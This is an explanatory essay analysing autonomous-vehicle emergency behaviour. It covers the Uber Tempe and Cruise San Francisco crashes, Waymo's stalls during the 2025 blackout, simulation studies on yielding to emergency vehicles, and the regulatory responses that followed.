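The radar detected her from about 107 metres away despite the darkness, whereas she appears in the camera recordings only two seconds before impact. But the software never labelled her a pedestrian, and its designers had not included crossing away from a crosswalk among the goals it could assign to people. It could still have predicted the crossing from her movement if it had labelled her a pedestrian for long enough to build up a history. At 1.5 seconds before impact it planned to steer round her on the right, but by 1.2 seconds she had moved too far for that to work.

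### A guard against false alarms

Uber's engineers defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take a deceleration above 7 metres per second squared or a jerk above 5 metres per second cubed. The car then followed a fixed procedure:

1. It held back its braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. In that second the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over.
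2. If the hazard remained but the car could now avoid it within both limits, it braked as hard as the limits allowed.
3. If the car could not avoid the collision within the limits, it sounded an alert and slowed down gradually. It did not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could set off needless extreme manoeuvres. Needless braking can get a car hit from behind. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though the report does not say whether needless braking caused any of these collisions.

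However, the procedure suppressed hard braking in most real emergencies as well as for false alarms. Uber defined an emergency as a collision that the car could not avoid within its limits. A second later, the car would be closer and the collision harder to avoid, so a real hazard that stayed in the car's path would almost always lead to the third step. The second step could help only if the person moved away or the first estimate had been too pessimistic.

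In Tempe, the suppression began when the car was travelling at 70 kilometres per hour, about 22 metres from the point of impact, and ended less than 4 metres from it. The car then sounded its alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 63 kilometres per hour. Much of the drop in speed came from the car slowing for a right turn it had already planned at the next junction.

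The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the rules' effect, ignoring any lag in the brakes. At Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared, the car needed 27 metres to stop, so by then it could not have stopped in time within that limit. If it had started braking at once but kept to the jerk limit, it would have hit her at about 50 kilometres per hour, because deceleration would have taken 1.4 seconds to build up to 7, longer than the time remaining. With a jerk limit of 20 metres per second cubed, which Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 35 kilometres per hour.

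Slowing down also gives a pedestrian time to walk clear. Volvo simulated the crash with the XC90's emergency braking on, which would have acted 1.4 seconds before impact. In the simulation, which assumed ideal sensors, the car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 16 kilometres per hour in the other three. Uber turned off Volvo's emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between the two systems' commands.

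Uber relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies, but the car did not alert her when the suppression began. Phone records show that she was streaming a television programme, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, but noted that people are very poor at watching for failures in a system that rarely fails. Uber had set a high threshold for switching to hard braking on the assumption that the operator would prevent harm if the system missed an emergency.

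### Multiplying a risk of zero

Higher safety weights would probably not have saved the woman in Tempe. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, none of the paths the software predicted for her crossed the car's own, so the planner presumably used a collision risk close to zero. In the earlier merging example, doubling the weight at night compensated for an underestimated risk, but doubling it has little effect when the estimated risk is close to zero.

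A better estimate, however, would have been enough to make the car brake, even with ordinary weights. If the software had assigned a 1% chance to the object continuing into the car's lane, the penalty would have been 40 points, based on the 4,000 points per collision used in the worked examples. The discomfort of hard braking adds only 2 points, and each second of delay adds 1. The constant relabelling was also a sign that the predictions were unreliable, which a planner could have treated as a reason to slow down.

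Once the software recognised the emergency, the weights didn't matter for a different reason. The delay and the limits had ruled out hard braking, so the planner could not choose it, however large the penalty for hitting a person. When Uber's engineers set the delay and the limits, they in effect traded off needless braking against real collisions, and those settings stayed the same regardless of how certain or serious the danger was.

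### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 40 kilometres per hour. By then it had made several changes:

- The software kept an object's previous positions when the label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk.
- The car no longer waited before emergency braking, and it braked hard even if it could only reduce the force of an impact.
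- The jerk limit rose from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed.
- Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking stayed on.
- Each car carried two people, and a camera system checked whether the one at the wheel was watching the road.

NTSB's companion *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how Uber reran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. The new version recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Stopping from that distance takes a deceleration of about 2.5 metres per second squared, well below the old limit of 7. In this simulation, better recognition made emergency braking unnecessary. The new emergency rules would matter when recognition still comes late.

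Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay. This is encouraging, but the result applies to speeds of up to 40 kilometres per hour and to software that had also improved in other ways, so it does not show that the delay was unnecessary with the old software at 72 kilometres per hour.

### San Francisco: a stop that lasted a twentieth of a second

The main technical source on the second crash is an analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which Cruise (2024) commissioned and released as an appendix to a law firm's report. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the analysis's scattered timings into one sequence. The empty robotaxi had stopped at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. Both cars then set off towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction.

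| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event | Robotaxi's speed (km/h) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −7.9 | A pedestrian steps onto the crosswalk against the signal | 9 |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 22 |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane, with oncoming traffic ahead of her | 24 |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | 28 |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead | 30 |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer | 31 |
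| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 30 |
| 1.78 | It stops with her underneath | 0 |
| 1.83 | It moves off again | Rising to at most 12 |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers another stop | Slowing |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest about 6 metres (20 feet) further on | 0 |

The Nissan's driver fled. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided the pedestrian completely only if it had called for braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact, no later than the moment she landed. It braked half a second after that moment. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would probably have hit her too.

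Koopman does not accept this as a sufficient defence, since developers promote automated cars for their fast reactions. He also points out that the robotaxi had more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was still crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down when approaching someone on a crosswalk. The prediction was correct, but the higher speed left less room when the Nissan threw her back.

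This is the point in either crash where different weights might most plausibly have helped. If the planner had put more weight on approaching pedestrians slowly, or less on progress, the robotaxi could have been further back and travelling more slowly when the pedestrian landed. Neither analysis tests how much slower it would have needed to go. Different weights would have been less useful for the danger from the Nissan. The software's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision, but the planner did not account for a collision or for her being thrown sideways. When the Nissan hit her, the software was not predicting that either of them would enter the robotaxi's path.

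### The wrong kind of collision

After an impact, Cruise's software estimated how serious it was and whether it had occurred at the front, rear or side, then selected a stopping manoeuvre. It located the impact using the positions of objects it had been tracking just beforehand. The pedestrian was lying so close to the robotaxi that its LiDAR sensors could detect only her raised leg. Her tracked position did not match her real one, and the software recorded a side impact.

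The system would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact. Its less severe response to a side impact was an "outermost lane stop", which meant pulling over to the edge of the road. The object's classification made no difference this time, because the collision system treated everything other than a motor vehicle as a possible person. That precaution failed to protect her because the system was wrong about where she was.

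Exponent describes pulling over as a way to reach a minimal risk condition away from moving traffic. A minimal risk condition is the stable stopped state that an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot or should not continue. Moving to the kerb could be sensible after a scrape along the side, since a car standing in a traffic lane may cause another crash. But this robotaxi was already stationary in the outermost lane. It moved partly because its map misplaced the edge of that lane, so the software did not classify its position as a suitable place to stop.

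Koopman points out that the term overstates what the industry standard requires. The standard requires a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, which may not be the least dangerous option available. The manoeuvre itself can injure someone, and a planner that considers only the final stopping place will not account for that risk.

The left side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs but did not track them. Two seconds after the robotaxi moved off, a wheel began to spin because her body was resisting the movement. Eventually a fault monitor responded to the difference between the wheel speeds by putting the car into a degraded state, a mode meant for equipment faults, and it stopped. Otherwise it might have dragged her for up to 30 metres. Remote assistants connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then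 it was already moving.

### A late response and a false one

In Tempe, the Uber car switched to emergency behaviour late and under tight restrictions. Recognising the danger earlier, responding without delay and braking harder would all have helped. In San Francisco, the Cruise robotaxi switched promptly, but its response suited a different kind of collision. Switching faster would not have helped, and a more forceful pullover could have worsened the pedestrian's injuries.

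Uber's one-second wait was dangerous because the car travelled nearly 19 metres during it. Cruise's robotaxi, however, was stationary after its first stop, so waiting there would have kept it from dragging the pedestrian and given the remote assistants time to look. Koopman recommends waiting like this after a collision, even if the car blocks the road, and suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to get its cars moving. Waiting also carries a risk, since other traffic may hit the stationary car, but on a city street at night that risk has to be weighed against the risk of moving a car that has just hit something its software can no longer locate.

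The published parts of the analysis describe a choice among prepared manoeuvres and do not mention a weighted sum. If Cruise's software did use weights at this stage, a heavier weight on safety might even have favoured the pullover. Leaving the traffic lane could look safer with the pedestrian supposedly beside the car and the lane edge supposedly further away.

Weights become useful if the software considers several possibilities instead of concluding that the impact was from the side. On the scale used in the worked examples, waiting a minute for a remote assistant adds 60 points for delay. If moving with a person underneath counts as another collision, at 4,000 points, waiting is better whenever the chance that someone is there exceeds 1.5%. After an impact with a possible pedestrian whose position is uncertain, the chance is surely higher than that. With the everyday weights, the car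 would have stayed where it was, provided that waiting was one of the options.

Koopman proposes a stricter rule that needs no such calculation. Before a car moves after a collision, it should have located every vulnerable road user, including anyone who may be under it. Locating people would always take priority over clearing the road, much as it would in a rulebook. The rule would have worked in San Francisco only if the software had treated the poorly tracked pedestrian as someone it still had to locate. If it had wrongly placed the pedestrian beside the car with high confidence, the rule could have been satisfied.

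### What Cruise changed, and what it kept private

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. One reason it gave was that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the day after the crash. The law firm found that Cruise's staff had played, or tried to play, the full video in their meetings with officials, sometimes over a poor connection, but had not mentioned the dragging aloud. After the suspension, Cruise stopped all its driving operations across the country, and in November it recalled 950 vehicles.

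In a statement published with the investigation in January 2024, Cruise accepted the findings and said it had updated its software "to address the underlying issues". It also created the post of chief safety officer, and its chief executive and several other leaders left. Cruise did not explain in the statement how the updated software decides whether to move after a collision, or include a rerun of the crash like Uber's. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether Cruise corrected this error about the point of impact or made its cars more cautious whenever that point is uncertain.

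The technical analysis has similar gaps. Cruise blacked out much of it as confidential, including large parts of the section on how the car responds to a collision. Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, objects that Cruise concealed even the number of cameras on the car. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. Exponent's admissions are therefore more persuasive than its defence of the first collision. For example, it concludes that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something, and would not have driven on without finding out what.

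## Waymo in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

The Cruise robotaxi should have stayed where it was after its first stop in 2023 until a remote assistant had looked at the scene. But during the San Francisco blackout on 20 December 2025, so many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at once to wait for remote assistants that they blocked junctions, buses and emergency crews.

### Dark signals and unanswered requests

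A fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E cut power to about 130,000 customers, and traffic signals went dark across nearly a third of the city. According to Smart Cities Dive (2025), the main outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. Sometimes the car also sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. Remote assistants generally give guidance or approval and do not steer the car, according to Markey (2026), a US senator's letter to the federal road safety regulator. The seven companies in the senator's inquiry refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene.

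According to Waymo's filing with California's Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026), its cars encountered some dark signals from noon and handled them for several hours, but at about 5 pm requests rose well above normal and responses slowed. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 pm and began parking the cars or calling them back to depots. At a hearing on 2 March 2026, city supervisors asked why it had not acted sooner. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo answered that it wanted passengers to finish their trips. The outlet adds that PG&E's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic.

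Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. Some cars stopped more than once, so KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) overcounts when it reports these stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. After more than 96% of the 1,593 stops, the car drove on by itself. That leaves about 64, which matches Waymo's statement to KQED that its own roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and first responders moved two.

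City records suggest that first responders moved at least four Waymo cars. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA), in its *Reply Comments* (2026), counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another held up a public transport vehicle for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes on these calls. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Since July 2026, a state law has required an answer within 30 seconds.

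The surge in requests does not explain every obstruction. The first firefighters to reach the burning substation, at 2:20 pm, found a Waymo car blocking traffic there. Waymo says requests did not surge until more than two and a half hours later.

### How a small rise in requests produces long waits

The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026) complains that Waymo's filing does not give the number of requests, the response times or the number of cars stuck at dark junctions. The Alliance represents drivers who compete with Waymo, but its complaint is accurate, so a calculation has to use invented figures.

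Suppose ten assistants each take 30 seconds on average to deal with a request. Together they can handle 20 a minute. If requests arrive at random at a rate of λ per minute, and handling times also vary at random, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait in minutes before an assistant picks up a request:

wait = C/(20 − λ)

Here C is the share of requests that arrive when all ten assistants are busy. As λ approaches 20, the denominator approaches zero and the wait grows very quickly.

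| Requests per minute | Share that find everyone busy | Average wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 4% | 0.2 s |
| 16 | 41% | 6 s |
| 18 | 67% | 20 s |
| 19 | 83% | 50 s |
| 19.5 | 91% | 109 s |

Going from 10 requests a minute to 16 adds only six seconds to the wait, but going from 18 to 19.5, an 8% increase, makes the wait more than five times as long.

Above 20 requests a minute, the queue keeps growing. At 22, it gains two cars a minute, so after an hour 120 cars are waiting and the newest will wait six minutes. If requests then fall to 18 a minute, the queue shrinks by only two cars a minute and takes another hour to clear. In San Francisco, most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. A backlog could explain that, though the cars also had to pass dark signals on their way back to the depots.

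The real queue was more complicated because a waiting car makes no new requests, which slows the queue's growth, but can also block other cars and cause them to make requests.

### The delay to everyone else

On the scale used in the worked examples, the penalty is 1 point for each second of delay and 4,000 points for a collision. Suppose that requesting confirmation at a junction where the software's confidence is low cuts the probability of a collision by 0.015. This lowers the expected collision penalty by 60 points, so a request is worthwhile if the answer comes within a minute. At 18 requests a minute, the wait and the answer together take 50 seconds, so the car should request confirmation. At 19 requests a minute, they take 80 seconds, so it should not, unless waiting has some other benefit.

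This comparison includes only the car's own delay. Each request also takes up 3 seconds of the team's combined time, so while the assistants are overloaded, every later request waits 3 seconds longer. If 22 requests a minute arrive for an hour, a request at the start of that hour delays 1,320 others by a total of 66 minutes. The penalty for that delay is 3,960 points, almost as much as for a collision. Because the delay falls entirely on other people, a car that scores only its own trip won't count this penalty and will keep requesting help.

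A heavier safety weight would make the queue for confirmation longer. If Waymo's planner used weights like these and doubled the one on safety during a blackout, confirmation would be worth 120 points instead of 60, and cars would keep joining the queue until an answer took two minutes. Nobody outside Waymo knows whether its software weighs confirmation against delay in this way or follows a fixed rule that certain situations need confirmation. Under a fixed rule, cars would join the queue however long it was.

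Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, notes that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may mean releasing the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each vehicle "as independent rather than as part of a broader system". For example, if five cars stand in a line, an assistant who answers the front car first could release all five, while an answer to the last car is useless until the other four have moved. Smith suspects that poor methods for sorting and assigning requests lengthened the delays beyond what a staff shortage would cause, but says this is speculation. Waymo later told the supervisors that it had created a kind of triage system for operational problems, according to the county transportation authority's summary of the hearing (SFCTA, 2026).

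Smith also questions whether a car waiting in a traffic lane has reached a minimal risk condition. In the industry's classification, a level 4 vehicle must be able to reach that condition without human help, while a level 3 vehicle may rely on a person to take over. Smith argues that if a robotaxi pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, level 3 may be the more accurate label. A car that pulled over before asking for help would still have to wait, but it would block fewer people.

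### A missing fact or a changed priority

Three days after the blackout, Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that it would send its whole fleet information about regional outages so that cars could cross dark junctions "more decisively". By the end of January, its staff could mark a region as blacked out, and an internal alert told them when requests about dark signals suddenly increased. At the March hearing, product director Chinmay Jain said that cars at dark lights in a regional outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

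Information about an outage can change what a car does without changing its priorities. Suppose that on an ordinary day one signal in 1,000 is out, and that the software mistakes one working signal in 1,000 for a dark one, perhaps because a lorry hides the lamps. When a signal looks dark, the probability that it is dark is only about 50%. In a district where half the signals are out, the same observation gives a probability of 99.9%. A car that requires a probability of 99% before it proceeds will ask for help on the ordinary day and proceed in the blackout, although its threshold is the same both times. Its cameras could not have shown how widespread the outage was, because they show one junction and the outage covers a third of the city.

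However, Waymo's description suggests that this was only part of the problem. The company told the regulator that its cars recognise inactive signals confidently in most situations, and that they request confirmation that it is "safe and appropriate to proceed". If the doubt is about whether other drivers will take turns, knowing that the whole district has lost power does not remove it. Dropping the request then means accepting a little more risk in exchange for less delay, which is a change of priority. Waymo also said that it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when it began operating and was now adjusting them to the size of its fleet. The update therefore probably changes both the information a car has and when it should request confirmation, but Waymo has not published the rule or any weights behind it.

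The blackout marker is a context detector, and staff can set it too late or leave it on too long. In the invented example, if power returns but the marker stays on, the car still calculates a 99.9% probability that the signal is dark, when the true probability is 50%. It would stop, take its turn and go, but half of these signals would be working, so the car would run some red lights. Confirmation requests guard against this error, so removing them makes it more important to update the marker street by street as the power comes back.

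The surge alert carries less risk because it only alerts staff to a problem. On 20 December, about 55 minutes passed between the surge and the suspension. The invented queue grows by two requests a minute, so 110 cars would be waiting by then and the newest would wait five and a half minutes. If staff acted after ten minutes, 20 cars would be waiting and the newest would wait one minute.

### Waymo's defence and the earthquake question

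Waymo's main defence is that its cars mostly worked. They crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, and the company blames the gridlock mainly on the scale of the outage, which led the city to advise people to stay at home. Waymo apologised for the disruption and took responsibility for its poor communication with the city, but told the regulator that the event raised no safety or reliability issue that needed new rules.

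The 7,000 crossings are good evidence that the cars can handle a dark junction, but weaker evidence about their effect on traffic, because Waymo does not say how long the cars waited first. A car that crossed after ten minutes might count as a success. Cars drove on by themselves after 96% of stops, but that figure has the same problem. SFMTA has asked for the time and place of each stop, which Waymo treats as confidential.

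Koopman blamed the car's decisions in his analysis of the Cruise crash, but he called this episode an "operational management failure" (Fortune, 2025). The queue largely supports this view, since requests that are harmless one at a time became harmful when the company could not answer them. But the software also left the cars standing in the road when no answer came, so they would need a safer way to wait even with better management.

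Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* quotes Koopman's demand that regulators now require "some sort of proof that the earthquake scenario will be handled properly". Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, want robotaxi companies to need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size. Cummings also wants backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. KQED reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide. Sharing operators between cities works well when the cities are busy at different times, but in an emergency, hundreds of cars in one city need help at once.

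More staff would not be enough in an earthquake. Smith points out that if wireless communications had failed along with the power, the cars could not have received remote assistance. Waymo's remedy also depends on a connection that an earthquake might cut, because a car without one might not learn that its district was blacked out. The kind of proof Koopman wants would therefore have to cover what a car does when it is unsure, has no connection and may be stopped on an evacuation route.

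SFMTA asked the Public Utilities Commission to make disaster planning an early priority and to have companies test their emergency plans in exercises with the city. The proposed *Track 1A Decision* (2026), which the commission issued in September, covers exemptions, permits, airports and vehicles built without driver controls. It has no section on disaster planning, although the wider proceeding remains open.

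Two later disruptions in San Francisco tested how Waymo manages its fleet, but not the blackout update. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars caused jams on 18 November because they could not get through flooded streets. Waymo said that it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, and it paused the service at about 11 am (The Machine Record, 2026, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). Having fewer cars on the road limits how many can get stuck and, unlike the blackout marker, does not require Waymo to have prepared for that particular kind of emergency.

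## Making way for emergency services: simulations and US robotaxis

In the earlier solid-line example, no choice of weights made the car give way to an ambulance, because none of its objectives measured the ambulance's delay. In *Safe and Efficient Manoeuvring for Emergency Vehicles in Autonomous Traffic*, Parada, Candela and colleagues (2022) trained simulated cars with an objective that measured this kind of delay.

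### Rewarding cars for the ambulance's speed

Each vehicle's reward at every step is, in words:

R = own speed + emergency vehicle's speed − collision risk − penalty for its own lane changes − penalty for the emergency vehicle's lane changes − 100 for a collision

Every term except the collision penalty lies between 0 and 1. In the paper, the risk term has a plus sign, but the results make sense only if risk lowers the reward. Risk is 0 when a car keeps enough distance to stop safely if the car ahead brakes, and rises to 1 when even the hardest braking might not prevent a crash. The two terms for the emergency vehicle encourage the other cars to move aside before it reaches them.

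The vehicles all drive in the same direction round a 400-metre loop with two or four lanes. Ordinary cars can go from 7 to 20 metres per second and the emergency vehicle up to 30. Every vehicle learns to choose among seven actions, such as braking hard or changing lane. Parada and colleagues compared the learned driving with two standard ways of simulating traffic: the Gipps model, in which drivers go as fast as a safe following distance allows, and an MPC cruise control.

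| Road | Method | Emergency vehicle's speed | Other cars' speed | Collision rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two lanes | Gipps | 19.8 m/s | 19.6 m/s | 15.3 |
| Two lanes | MPC | 14.3 m/s | 14.1 m/s | 1.0 |
| Two lanes | Learned | 22.7 m/s | 19.1 m/s | 0 |
| Four lanes | Gipps | 19.6 m/s | 19.5 m/s | 5.1 |
| Four lanes | MPC | 16.3 m/s | 14.9 m/s | 0 |
| Four lanes | Learned | 30.0 m/s | 19.9 m/s | 0 |

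With the learned policy, the emergency vehicle was 15% faster than in Gipps traffic on two lanes and 53% faster on four. The other cars slowed by only about half a metre per second on two lanes and not at all on four. But the cars in the two standard simulations never try to make way, so they are easy to beat. A better comparison is with cars that each learned to maximise their own speed and avoid their own collisions. These cars did not move aside, so the emergency vehicle had to keep overtaking and was slower and at greater risk. Each of these cars also had its own network, which makes training harder, so the lack of an objective to help the emergency vehicle may not explain the whole difference.

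Vehicles also need room to make way. The emergency vehicle was 44% faster than the others when there were 20 vehicles on the loop, but only 12% faster, at 11.4 metres per second, when there were 60.

Once the objective is added, someone still has to choose its weight. In tests with 30 vehicles, Parada and colleagues kept the weight on speed at 1 and raised the weight on risk. The emergency vehicle averaged 27.8 metres per second with no weight on risk, 18.9 with a weight of 0.5, and 7.2 with a weight of 1, when every vehicle drove at close to the minimum speed. Under the paper's risk formula and settings, a car following another at 20 metres per second needs a gap of about 127 metres to have no risk, and at 7 metres per second it needs about 17. Thirty vehicles on a 400-metre loop cannot all keep gaps of 127 metres, so they can remove the risk only by slowing down. In another test with 30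 vehicles, the emergency vehicle reached 26 metres per second, so that test presumably used a much smaller weight on risk, though the paper does not give it.

### An ambulance that drives for speed

Shu, Zhou and Zhang (2024), in *Agile Decision-Making and Safety-Critical Motion Planning for Emergency Autonomous Vehicles*, designed a planner for the emergency vehicle itself. The surrounding cars drive normally and do not make way, so the emergency vehicle has to find its own route through them:

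1. It treats the gaps between cars in three lanes as places it could move to, and discards any that are too short.
2. It picks the gap whose front car it expects to be furthest along the road several seconds later.
3. It searches for a series of lane changes that leads there, and rejects any with too little room between the cars.
4. An MPC planner drives towards the next gap. If the vehicle is not yet far enough ahead of the car behind that gap, it edges forward until it is, which Shu and colleagues call lane probing.

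The preference for speed comes mainly from the second step. The planner's cost weights are the same whether the vehicle keeps its lane, probes or changes lanes, and only the distances it must keep from other cars change. The table compares the planner with MOBIL, a standard lane-changing rule that also accounts for how much other drivers would have to brake. Each row covers 200 simulated drives.

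| Method | Distance in 40 s | Average closest gap | Smallest gap | Average jerk | Lane changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MOBIL | 475 m | 2.50 m | 1.75 m | 0.11 m/s³ | 1.8 |
| Emergency planner without probing | 499 m | 2.33 m | 0.84 m | 0.13 m/s³ | 3.8 |
| Emergency planner | 525 m | 2.26 m | 1.14 m | 0.22 m/s³ | 4.7 |

At its average pace, the MOBIL vehicle would need about 44 seconds to cover 525 metres, so the emergency planner saves about four seconds over that distance. But it passes closer to other cars and has twice the jerk. Shu and colleagues consider the gaps safe, but a gap of 1.14 metres leaves little room for sensor noise or for differences in how quickly people react, and they acknowledge that the system does not fully allow for either.

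An emergency vehicle already has speed, distance and comfort among its objectives, so Shu and colleagues only had to change the balance between them. Parada and colleagues had to add an objective, because an ordinary car gains nothing on its own trip by moving aside. Neither system has to detect when an emergency begins, because Shu and colleagues' vehicle is always on an urgent trip and every run by Parada and colleagues includes an emergency vehicle. A robotaxi spends nearly all its time away from emergencies, so it would also need a context detector.

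### The July 2026 letter

In a letter of 8 July 2026 to the developers of driverless vehicles, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026), the US road safety regulator, described "a clear pattern" of their vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. Some had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones.

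Some of these incidents are clearly failures of recognition. A car that blocks an ambulance may have failed to detect the siren, or may have detected it but had no reason or no room to move. NHTSA did not separate these causes. It called the inability "to detect and appropriately respond" a functional insufficiency, an engineering term for a design that is inadequate even when every part works as intended.

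NHTSA also rejected the idea that emergency scenes are "edge cases", the industry's term for rare and extreme situations. A scene that one car rarely meets can still be routine for a fleet. Waymo's cars drove 61.5 million miles from 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). At a hypothetical rate of one emergency scene every 10,000 miles, the fleet would have met more than 6,000.

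NHTSA named no company and gave no dates or totals, so its letter does not show how common the problem is or whether it is growing. Parada and colleagues mention a driverless car that blocked a fire engine on its way to an emergency in 2022. In August 2023, Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews and one collided with a fire engine. Cruise then agreed with California to halve its fleet. In the December 2025 blackout, a stalled Waymo car held up an ambulance.

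The letter told developers to work on the problem immediately and to expect meetings by the end of July, but it set no deadline for a solution and gave them no test to pass. NHTSA's accompanying press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, listed performance standards for automated vehicles among the projects the regulator had only begun. The best-documented change that summer, an update to Waymo's freeway software, is not evidence that the letter worked, because it followed a recall that Waymo had filed before the letter.

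### Waymo's cars leave the freeways twice

The recall covered 3,871 vehicles and followed incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May 2026, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* that in May a passenger filmed a Waymo car speeding through the cones of a construction zone and past police. Waymo took its cars off freeways for about two months, then brought them back in late July and early August with software that it said was better at recognising construction zones.

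Around 9 or 10 November, two highway patrol cars were weaving across the lanes of Interstate 280 in San Francisco to hold back the traffic behind them. Police use this manoeuvre, called a traffic break, to clear the road leading up to a crash or an obstacle. A Waymo car tried to pass them in the fast lane. When an officer swerved in front of it, the Waymo tried to go round. Nobody was hurt.

Waymo has not published the weights or rules that produced this, and several explanations fit. The software may have classified the patrol cars as slow, erratic drivers, in which case passing them would save time without breaking any of its rules. It may have recognised the police without treating their weaving as a signal to stay behind. A planner with more weight on safety might have stayed back from any swerving car. But it would also stay back from ordinary drivers who drift in their lane, and it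 still might not have treated the weaving as a signal to stay behind.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". It cited the traffic break and a construction closure on Highway 101 in Burlingame, which apparently involved three Waymo cars. Barmann does not date the closure but seems to connect it with the video from May. If so, it happened before the summer update and is not evidence that the update failed. But the DMV referred to "recurring incursions" and found that the earlier restriction and corrections had not been enough, which suggests that some came later.

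Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere, although the order applies only to California. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Testing with trained specialists continues (EconoTimes, 2026, *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction*). The order was still in force on 18 November, with no announced end date.

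The DMV gained the power to restrict part of a company's service only in April 2026. Before that it could only suspend or revoke a permit, so it had to negotiate the 2023 cut to Cruise's fleet. Under the California DMV's rules for commercial service, *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has corrected the problem, and the DMV must do so once it is satisfied. While a restriction is in force, the cars keep the priorities they had but stay off the roads where they have made these mistakes.

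### When officials announce the emergency

California also has a way to tell driverless cars about an emergency without relying on their cameras and microphones. Since 1 July 2026, section 38751 of the state's Vehicle Code, which the legal website FindLaw reproduces, has allowed an emergency official to send a company an "emergency geofencing message". The message identifies a place, for example by address or coordinates, and directs driverless cars to leave or avoid it. The law then works as follows:

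1. The official sets how long the restriction should last, based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency.
2. Within two minutes of receiving the message, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.
3. The official can extend the restriction if necessary.

Officials have two quicker ways to deal with a single obstructing car. The company must answer its emergency telephone line within 30 seconds, and an official standing beside the car must be able to reach a remote operator within 30 seconds through the car's voice link. The operator must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs.

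Here a person at the scene or in a dispatch centre detects the change in conditions. Someone who can see a burning building is a far more reliable detector than a microphone that picks up a faint siren. The official also doesn't need to know anything about the car's weights, because the message puts a place off limits and doesn't change them. This should work well for a large fire that lasts for hours.

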